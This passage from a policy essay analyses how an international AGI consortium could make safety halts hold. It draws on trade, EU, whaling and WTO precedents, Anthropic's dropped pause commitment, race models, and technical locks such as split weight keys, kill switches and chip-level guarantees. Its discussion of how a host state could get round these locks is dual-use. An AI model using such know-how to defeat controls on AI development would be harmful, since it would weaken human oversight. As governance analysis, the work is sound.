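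In one model of trade agreements, two governments repeatedly choose how high to set their trade barriers. Both do better in the long run if they both keep barriers low. But each sometimes comes under intense pressure from an industry that wants protection, and neither can predict when. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign, or sign only a weak agreement.

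With an escape clause, the government raises its trade barriers, pays an agreed penalty and returns to the agreement when the pressure passes. Like the override cost, the penalty must be high enough to discourage routine use but less than the government would lose by breaking the agreement. Paying it voluntarily also shows the other side that the government intends to return. This resembles Lohmann's model of a central bank, except that here the clause also affects whether there is an agreement at all.

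The theory predicts that a consortium's member states would give a safety body more power if they could override it but had to give something up to do so. Negotiators who insisted on an absolute veto might still get one, but over far fewer things. Governments might let the body stop releases but not training runs, or stop a run only for dangers on a short list.

### Does the evidence support the theory?

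The best evidence comes from trade. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied anti-dumping laws, a kind of escape clause that lets governments tax imports sold at unfairly low prices. Countries with these laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The cause is uncertain, because governments that already wanted open trade may have passed such laws to make it politically bearable.

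Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) looks beyond trade to a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Flexible provisions, such as escape clauses and limited duration, were more common where states faced more uncertainty about the future. This fits the theory and is relevant to AGI, whose future is highly uncertain. But the study covers the terms states chose, so it doesn't show whether they would have refused to sign without them.

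The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most relevant security example. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them, which is one of the most serious security commitments a state can make. A state may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must explain those events to the Security Council. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The withdrawal clause may have reassured governments that would otherwise have refused to sign, though many had no plans for a bomb and gave up little by signing.

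The International Criminal Court is harder for the theory to explain. Its founding treaty let a new member opt out, for its first seven years, of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. Only France and Colombia did so. More than 100 other states, including nuclear-armed Britain, joined without opting out, even though the court can prosecute their leaders. The United States, Russia and China did not join. This pattern supports the third premise better than the second, because many states gave up the final decision without needing a temporary exemption, while the great powers refused to give it up even with one on offer.

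In trade, too, governments have bypassed a formal override when they had an easier option. The postwar trade rules included an escape clause, under which a government that protected an industry had to compensate its trading partners or risk retaliation. Governments increasingly turned to anti-dumping duties, which required no compensation, and to informal deals in which exporters agreed to limit their sales. Member states of a consortium would likewise take the easiest way around a halt, however carefully the override was designed.

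The theory also assumes that governments will keep dealing with each other. A government accepts the penalty for escaping because it wants to benefit from future cooperation. If governments think that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead for good, there may be no future cooperation to protect, and a penalty that works in trade could have little effect. The same belief would make them less willing to accept an absolute veto.

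Koremenos's work on limited duration suggests another compromise, in which states accept an absolute veto for a trial period. Forethought's draft treaty is already temporary. Its members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A charter could make halts absolute for the first two generations of models and then require a new vote to keep the rule. Governments might sign this more readily because they could see how often the experts called a halt, and whether they were right, before committing for longer. But the trial would cover the least capable models and could end just as the dangerous ones arrived. Keeping the veto in force until the states agreed on a replacement could reduce that risk, but the large state would then have good reason to see the trial as permanent.

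## Whether an absolute veto would survive a crisis or a race

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan before it began, but a state can also sign a charter and stop complying later. Suppose the nine states have accepted an absolute veto, and the experts then halt a run that some governments badly want to finish. Those governments can openly break the rule, leave the consortium, deny the safety body members or money, or rewrite the charter. Governments have done each of these things under other international agreements, and AI companies have rewritten some of their own rules.

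### A deficit procedure that ministers stopped

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors their budgets and recommends action against those that overspend, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides. The Commission therefore has less power than a safety body with a veto, though the rules limit when ministers can stop a procedure.

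By 2003, the Council had found that France and Germany were overspending and had given both a deadline, which they missed. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) describes what followed. The Commission asked the Council's ministers to declare that neither country had done enough and to give both formal notice, the last step before sanctions. On November 25, 2003, the votes fell short of the required majority. Each country had to abstain only on its own case, so France and Germany could vote on each other's. Ministers then adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold as long as the two governments kept certain promises.

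The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the court annulled those conclusions. EU law listed every situation in which ministers could suspend a procedure, and this wasn't one of them. But the court refused to review the failed votes. It held that when ministers don't reach a majority, there is no decision to annul, and the procedure stops in practice. Because the procedure stopped by default, France and Germany could have had nearly everything they wanted without breaking the law.

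The day after the judgment, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations about the two countries until the autumn (King, 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*). In 2005, governments loosened the rules.

A consortium whose halts stay in force by default wouldn't have this gap, because a failed vote would leave the run stopped. Governments could restart it only by clearly violating the charter. A court might still rule too late. The Commission's case took 168 days from filing to judgment, even under an expedited procedure, and in the nine-state example the rival catches up after about 180 days.

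### Fines that pass unless ministers object

In 2011, after the euro crisis had begun, the EU reversed the default on fines for countries that use the euro. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, ministers first decide by an ordinary vote that a country has failed to correct its deficit. Within 20 days, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2% of the country's GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the participating states with at least 65% of their population, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. A halt that holds unless two thirds of the votes go against it has much the same design.

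The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* notes that the old rules produced no fines between 1997 and 2012. The first serious test of the new rules came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action.

The Commission may recommend cancelling a fine if economic circumstances are exceptional or the country submits a reasoned request. The official decision on Portugal, on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, found no exceptional circumstances. But Portugal had requested a fine of zero, citing its earlier budget cuts and reforms, and Spain had also made a request. The Commission proposed zero for both. On August 8, the Council decided not to reverse this, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*. Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* reports that governments did not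 want to restore the fines.

The reversed default made the Commission's proposal hard for ministers to overturn, whether it was harsh or lenient, so governments that wanted leniency only had to persuade the Commission. An absolute veto would expose safety experts to the same pressure, since nobody else could lift a halt. A charter could reduce that pressure by letting the experts lift a halt only on new technical evidence, not on a government's promise to be careful, and by requiring them to publish or at least record the evidence.

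The EU has never fined a euro country for its deficit, but it may soon. On November 24, 2026, the Commission said it would ask ministers to fine Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January, up to 0.02% of its previous year's GDP, according to Xinhua's *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (2026). That is a tenth of the 2011 amount, though ministers could repeat the fine every six months. The Commission also announced that procedures against eight other countries, including France, were on hold (ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026)), which may only mean that those countries are doing what ministers asked. If ministers approve the Bulgarian fine, the first fine will have taken more than two decades and will fall on a fairly small economy.

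### Two whaling nations

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Lifting the ban requires three quarters of the votes cast, so it resembles a safety halt that only a supermajority can override. Two countries that wanted to keep hunting avoided the ban in different ways.

The founding treaty of the International Whaling Commission lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it. Norway did this, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and stayed in the commission. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure and hunted under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme didn't qualify. In September 2018, Japan asked the members to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It announced its withdrawal that December,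 left on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial hunting the next day.

Japan stayed under a commercial whaling ban it disliked for more than 30 years, which is encouraging for an absolute veto. But it kept catching whales throughout, whaling is a tiny industry, and Japan had no rival six months behind it, as an AGI consortium might. When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic and kept to its own waters, so leaving did not free it from all limits.

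North Korea used a suspension to shorten the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to give only the one remaining day's notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. A consortium's charter should at least require a suspended notice period to restart in full.

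### An appeals court without judges

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, had something very like an absolute veto. Its rulings took effect unless every member government, including the winner, agreed to reject them, so no government could realistically override it. But appointing its seven members also required consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

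The United States has blocked the appointment of WTO appeals judges since 2017, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. Judges whose terms ended were not replaced, and in December 2019 only one remained, although each appeal needs three. The policy survived a change of government, since the Biden administration left the blockade in place, as Howse points out in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

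American officials say the WTO's Appellate Body had been breaking its own rules by creating rights and obligations that no government had agreed to, and they count 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. On November 24, 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the body's vacant seats, and the United States refused again (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). The United States rejects the argument that the body should operate fully while members discuss reform. In the meantime, some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

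The empty Appellate Body also helps governments that lose a case. Lower panels still issue rulings, but the loser can appeal, and the ruling then has no effect because nobody can hear the appeal. The United States did this in February 2026 in a dispute over its clean energy tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

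If a charter protects the safety body's decisions but not its seats, governments could disable the body in the same way. If appointments in the nine-state consortium needed consensus, a state with 6% of the votes could empty the body over a few years by blocking them. If they needed a simple majority, the large state could do this alone. Two simple protections are to keep experts in office until their successors arrive and to let the remaining experts fill any seat that governments leave vacant for, say, 60 days.

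A stronger protection is to make runs depend on the experts' approval, because a state that blocks appointments then stops its own project too.

The safety body's funding is easier to protect. If the body costs $60 million a year, paying for ten years in advance would take $600 million, about 9% of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2028. Governments could then defund its experts only by taking back money they had already paid.

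### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause AI development, the best-known commitment of its kind, lasted about two and a half years. The company made it in September 2023, in a Responsible Scaling Policy that called for a pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment.

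One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models alone.

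Anthropic also argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase describes what the company gave up rather well, since Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to be untied later.

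Anthropic has replaced the pause with published safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In override terms, it replaced a halt with a duty to give reasons. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its word, and sums up their worry as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The policy did push Anthropic to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it has used since May 2025, so the outsiders who conclude that no company's safety commitments are worth anything go too far. But the company had always been free to amend its policy, and it did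 so before reaching the levels at which a pause would have been most expensive.

The earlier policy already contained the escape clause about less cautious competitors that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. A lawful way out did not save the commitment.

### OpenAI's clause and OpenAI's board

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

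A consortium could reasonably copy OpenAI's conditions. They are triggered by a release that anyone can observe, which is harder to invent than an intelligence report about a rival's progress. Their weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show that a formal power can be ineffective in practice. The company belonged to a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could overrule the board. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

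A later outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so this wasn't a safety halt. But although nobody could override the directors, they lost their power in less than a week because the staff could take their work elsewhere. The exit cost had fallen almost to zero. A safety body would face the same threat if the large state offered the consortium's engineers jobs in a national project on the day of a halt.

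### How far companies can stand in for states

Anthropic made its promise alone, so it had no partners who could hold it to the promise or who lost anything under an agreement when the company changed its mind. A government that broke a charter would wrong eight other governments. Companies are also easier to abandon than governments, because staff and customers can move to a competitor within days. A developer that stops for a year may run out of money, but a government won't go bankrupt because a training run stops.

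Governments can also offer the rival a treaty, restrict its supply of chips or threaten it, whereas Anthropic could do little more than publish its worries and hope others followed. This makes a long pause more realistic for states than for companies.

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage has a stronger motive to resume than any company worried about lost sales. Anthropic presents safety as its reason for existing, so it was probably a favourable test of whether a developer would keep to a halt. The company record is therefore good evidence that a halt comes under strain when it binds only one developer, as it would for a consortium with a rival six months behind. It is weaker evidence about a halt that binds every serious competitor, because no company has ever worked under one.

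### Why a close rival makes safety expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

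A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team holds back as long as

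*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Leader's safety when *e* = 1 | Leader's safety when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |

As its lead shrinks, the leader cuts safety towards zero. A government could use this to argue against a halt. If a six-month lead counts as 0.5 and *e* = 1, a 90-day halt reduces the lead to 0.25, and the leader will take half as much care as before when work resumes.

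That assumes the leader is free to cut safety after the halt, which a veto is supposed to prevent. The paper doesn't consider a leader that has bound itself, but its payoffs imply what would happen. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.25. Without a veto, the leader wins at 25% safety, so the risk of disaster is 75%. If a veto holds it to full safety, the second team overtakes it at just under 75% safety. The risk of disaster falls to about 25%, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to zero. A government would therefore have an incentive to break the veto, even if it fully accepted the experts' estimate of the danger.

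Lower enmity (*e*) and fewer teams reduce the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the overall risk is 42% when all teams know each other's capabilities. Halving *e* cuts it to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. Both results favour a consortium that merges several national projects, but they don't show that its veto would hold against an outside rival.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information increases the risk. In the same two-team race, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and zero if neither team knows even that. A secret report that the rival is close would therefore be dangerous whether or not it was true. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder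 for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can't make a deal. Two governments that want to stop together each need to see that the other has stopped.

People seem to respond to a race roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may behave differently from participants in a laboratory game, but the result suggests that the veto would be most at risk just after the rival had overtaken the consortium.

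### Does an override keep the experts in the room?

Supporters of a lawful override argue that it would leave the experts in place, whereas governments that have to break the rules to end a halt will probably get rid of the experts too. Opponents answer that a lawful override makes it easier to give in to pressure, and that governments will soon use it routinely.

| Case | Was there a lawful way out? | What happened | Which side it favours |
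|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Only if every member agreed | The United States left its seats empty | An override |
| Whaling ban | Yes for Norway, none left for Japan | Norway stayed and Japan left | An override |
| OpenAI's board | No | Most of the directors who acted lost their seats | An override, weakly |
| EU deficits, 2003 | Not for what ministers did | The Commission survived and backed off | Neither |
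| Anthropic's pause | Yes, a clause about competitors | The company dropped the pause anyway | An absolute veto |
| Canada's notwithstanding clause | Yes, by simple majority | Courts kept working, but overrides became common | An absolute veto |

The whaling case is the best evidence for an override because it compares two countries with similar aims under the same ban. It also shows that an override may keep a country in an agreement without stopping the banned activity, since Norway has remained a member but has hunted whales commercially since 1993. The WTO case is less clear because American officials objected to two decades of the judges' reasoning, not just to individual rulings. The power to set aside an occasional ruling might not have satisfied them.

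The EU case suggests that an overseer can survive a breach. Ministers ignored the Commission in 2003 but kept working with it, presumably because they needed it for many other things. A safety body would likewise be harder to discard if, besides ordering halts, its designers had it do work that governments value, such as testing models, certifying them for sale and warning governments about a rival's systems.

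The evidence that overrides become routine is strongest where they are easy to use, as with Canada's notwithstanding clause. The national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act was also easy to use. It went unused for decades, but its first use covered a whole industry. The power to overrule the central bank is much harder to use, and Canadian and Australian governments have never used it.

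Recent EU practice falls somewhere in between. The EU has given governments extra room for defence spending, partly because of American demands (Euronews, 2025). In November 2026, Germany avoided a deficit procedure through an exception (UNN, *ЄС пригрозив Німеччині та Франції санкціями через надмірний дефіцит бюджету*, 2026). But when Bulgaria used the defence clause, ministers still opened a procedure against it because defence spending didn't account for its whole excess (Eunews, 2026). A measurable limit can keep an exception from becoming the rule, at least for a small country.

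The earlier cost model can show how much it matters whether overrides become a habit. As before, an override costs 8, and a breach costs 14 and ends the consortium. Suppose that, out of every ten halts, resuming would gain governments 6 in six cases, 10 in three and 16 in one. The table gives the average number of halts that hold.

| Halts ordered | Absolute veto | Override cost stays at 8 | Override cost falls by a fifth with each use | Chance that an absolute veto has broken up the consortium |
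|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 65% |
| 20 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

If the penalty for overriding a halt never falls, an absolute veto and an override rule save about the same number of halts over the first ten. After that, the override rule does better because the consortium still exists under it. If each override reduces the penalty for the next by a fifth, the penalty drops to 5.1 after two overrides. Governments then override even ordinary halts, where they gain only 6, and the safety body can only advise.

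If only three halts occur, an absolute veto preserves more of them, but the consortium has a one-in-four chance of breaking up. A project that expects to build AGI within a few years may well have no more than three halts.

Drafters can try to keep overrides from becoming easier with each use. The first might need the votes of six of the nine states, the second seven and the third eight. The requirement would return to six only after several years without an override. A government that used an override early would make its next one harder to pass. The rule would probably be easiest to agree on at the start, when no government knows which halt it will most want to lift.

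## Whether technical locks can make the rule hold

A government can break any of these rules by ordering its engineers to switch the machines back on. Some designers would therefore build the voting rule into the machines, so that an order alone couldn't restart a halted run.

Forethought's plan has two such locks. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Each founding member's leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought wants both locks in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once the project has built AGI. The locks could also protect a safety halt from a state that wants to resume work alone.

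The same plan puts half of the computing capacity in the United States, which makes both locks harder to enforce. Forethought accepts this drawback because a US location makes the project more attractive to Washington and American electricity is generally cheaper. Its draft treaty text keeps the location rule but omits both locks.

### Splitting a key among nine governments

Forethought suggests using threshold secret sharing, which Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The method divides a secret into pieces so that any *k* of them are enough to rebuild it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

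The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so a consortium would probably encrypt the file and split the key, which is a long random number. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three states should be able to rebuild it.

1. A machine picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to draw the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. The key is the line's height at *x* = 0.
2. State A receives *f*(1) = 8, state B receives *f*(2) = 11, and state C receives *f*(3) = 14. The machine then erases the line and the key.
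3. To rebuild the key, A and C pool their numbers. The line climbs from 8 to 14 in two steps, so it rises by 3 per step, and one step back from A's point it is at 5.

State A alone knows only one point, and a line through that point can have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so every key is exactly as likely as it was before A saw its point. For example, with the prime 17, A's number fits each of the 17 possible keys equally well.

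For nine states, six of which must agree, the machine draws a curve instead of a line:

*f*(*x*) = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

It takes at least six points to determine this curve, so any six states can open the lock, and any four can keep it closed by withholding their pieces. If three states lose theirs, the other six can still rebuild the key, but each of them then has a veto. If four destroy theirs, the model is permanently lost unless somebody kept another copy. Four governments that feared a takeover might go that far, though they might hesitate if they wanted only a pause.

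Forethought has also suggested distributing encrypted chunks of the weights. If running the model required every chunk, any founder could veto it, so a two-thirds rule requires something like Shamir's method.

A consortium can replace the pieces without changing the key by drawing a new curve that starts at the same height, as *How to Share a Secret* explains. Old pieces don't combine with new ones, which helps if a thief has stolen a few. But six governments that kept their old pieces could still combine them to recover the key, so after expelling a member, the consortium should encrypt the weights again with a new one.

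### Keys that count states and votes that count money

If every founder gets one piece of the key, control of the lock doesn't depend on funding. Under Forethought's rules, the United States could win a vote to continue a training run with its 52%, and four other founders could then withhold their pieces. Conversely, six small states in the nine-state example could decrypt the model without the large state, even though they hold only 36% of the votes.

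Drafters can fix this by handing out pieces in proportion to votes. *How to Share a Secret* gives the example of a company whose president holds three pieces, each vice-president two and each executive one, with three pieces needed to sign. In the consortium, one piece for every 2% of the votes would give the large state 26 pieces and each small state three, or 50 in total. A two-thirds rule would then require 34 pieces.

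| States that want to resume | Treaty rule: two thirds of votes and six states | One piece each, six needed | Pieces by weight, 34 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state and three small ones | Fails | Locked (4) | Opens (35) |
| Large state and five small ones | Passes | Opens (6) | Opens (41) |
| Six small states | Fails | Opens (6) | Locked (18) |
| All eight small states | Fails | Opens (8) | Locked (24) |

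Neither lock matches the treaty rule by itself. Encrypting the model weights twice, with one key split equally among the states and the other split by voting weight, would reproduce the rule exactly. The large state would probably insist on at least the key split by voting weight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that, in a similar scheme for chips, major states would demand enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could otherwise collude against them.

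Forethought's proposal gives safety experts no piece of the key. A consortium that wanted its safety body to have an absolute veto could add a layer of encryption that only that body can remove. If it wanted governments to be able to override the veto, it could store the key to that layer in two forms, one that the safety body can release and one that six governments can rebuild together.

A split key can't enforce the other two limits on overrides, the 90-day wait and the requirement to publish reasons. Six governments could combine their pieces on day 0 without publishing anything. To enforce the wait, the consortium would need a device with its own clock that all nine governments trusted, and no machine can judge whether the published reasons are good.

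### One state to stop, six to resume

A key can't stop a run that is already under way, so Forethought adds switches that can. Any founder could use a switch alone, so the government least willing to halt couldn't prevent it. Restarting would take six founders. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan similarly makes halting easier than restarting.

Suppose each of the nine states has a 5% chance every year of stopping the work for a bad reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With the error rates used earlier, a six-state rule leaves 27% of mistaken halts in place, so the consortium would face roughly a 10% chance each year of a mistaken halt that lasts. That may be acceptable, but even the mistaken halts that are overridden would delay the work by days or weeks.

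Self-interested halts are harder to deal with. A state could stop the run to demand more chips or a larger share of the profits, or because its own companies were falling behind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the same problem with chips that stop working unless every approving state signs a renewal, because any one state could refuse to sign until it got what it wanted. Its suggested remedy is to let a majority extend the existing permission while the dispute continues.

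That remedy doesn't suit a safety halt, because a majority could use it to keep a dangerous run going. A better design would let one state's switch stop the work for, say, three days, after which the run could resume unless the safety body confirmed the halt. This would give a government with a real warning time to show it to the experts, and would limit a government looking for concessions to three days of leverage.

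Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. A milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder a share of the chips and the ability to destroy that share if others break the agreement. Few governments would destroy their own chips to win a small concession. But if the eight small states divided half of the chips equally, each would own about 6%, and destroying one state's share would barely slow the run. Even if all eight acted together, the large state could continue at half speed. Destroying chips is a fairly good way to punish a takeover but a poor way to carry out a safety halt, which has to stop everything and may turn out to be a false alarm.

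### What the host government controls

Encryption protects a model only while it is stored. When a model is training or answering questions, its weights must be decrypted on the chips, and a government that takes over the data centre then doesn't need anyone's piece of the key. For encryption to protect a halt, the operators must shut the chips down, clear their memory and keep only encrypted copies. The large state's best opportunity to seize a usable model is therefore before the halt takes effect, or in the hours just after.

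The host government also has to help guard the building. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, which found that developers may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. In a consortium, the government providing that help may be the one most likely to take the model. The other eight could station inspectors in the data centre, but the inspectors would only be able to notice a takeover, not resist it.

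A simple kill switch has the same weakness, since the host can disconnect it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, and four of the proposals include kill switches. They treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But they assess only technical feasibility, not questions of sovereignty. The host government can also turn the power back on, as the American government could at a facility in Texas.

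Even a perfect lock protects only one model. A state that keeps its chips and engineers can train another, using what the engineers learned from the first.

The United States' partners could cut off its supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. ASML is Dutch and two of the memory firms are South Korean, which gives leverage to two of the founding countries in Forethought's proposal. But a cutoff would work slowly because the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and the race in the nine-state example lasts about six months.

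Secrecy is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, which studied only large sites, had located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state could therefore hide a small project in a smaller data centre, but it could hardly hide a frontier training run. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the largest run possible in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, 500 times the 10-megawatt threshold. Hiding such work will become easier as better algorithms let smaller clusters do it.

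### Putting the rule into the chips

Because the host controls the building, research from 2025 and 2026 proposes putting the lock in the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor would enforce rules that only an agreed group of governments could change. One possible rule would require several governments to approve a large training run. The processor could also encrypt the weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could use them.

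Under this design, the chips would stop unless they received new signed instructions at regular intervals, for example every three months. Cutting the cable would not help the host, because its chips would shut down without new instructions. With a three-month interval, a state that seized the data centre just after a renewal would have nearly three months to finish a halted run, so a consortium would want renewals every few days.

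*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if one government's signature is enough to extend old instructions, that government can publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures prevents this but makes hostage-taking easier.

None of this is ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

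| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Deployable now | Can't watch continuously |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | Years to design and manufacture |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative | No prototype |

A consortium most needs what the last row describes. Ansari lists basic questions that nobody has answered, such as who chooses the signatories, how they store their keys, and what happens if one of them doesn't respond. For a halted run, the charter should treat silence as a refusal, but a power cut in one capital could then stop the whole project.

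Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years to deploy them widely. A consortium could skip much of the second period by installing the chips only in its own data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers options from new software on existing chips to custom hardware, so a weak version could come sooner. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

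The locks may not need to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that a government with specialised laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips but not, realistically, on thousands of them, and that inspectors only need to be able to detect attempts afterwards. This standard works better against unauthorised training than against theft, because resuming a large run takes thousands of unlocked chips, whereas *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that extracting a finished model may take only one.

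That paper also gives a reason to be wary of strong locks. In its model, two powers have an agreement worth 1 to each of them. Winning a race is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, and the first power to break the agreement wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Both keep the agreement as long as

*W*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1

If *W*, the value of winning, is 1.5 and *r* is 10%, the agreement holds while *q* is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit drops to 56%. A lock that slows down a state that breaks away reduces *q*. But if that state has secretly found a way around the lock, *q* rises, because its partners can't respond while their own chips are still locked. The paper therefore predicts that agreements that only verify what states do will be more stable than agreements that chips enforce, provided that verification addresses the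 danger. In a consortium, the small states would be safer if they could unlock their own chips soon after a proven breach.

### What breaking away would cost

The nine-state example can show how much more a state would lose by leaving if the lock works. Suppose the experts halt a 120-day training run with 60 days left, and the rival, six months behind, would reach the same result 240 days after the halt. Suppose also that the large state leaves immediately with half of the chips, and that training speed depends only on the number of chips.

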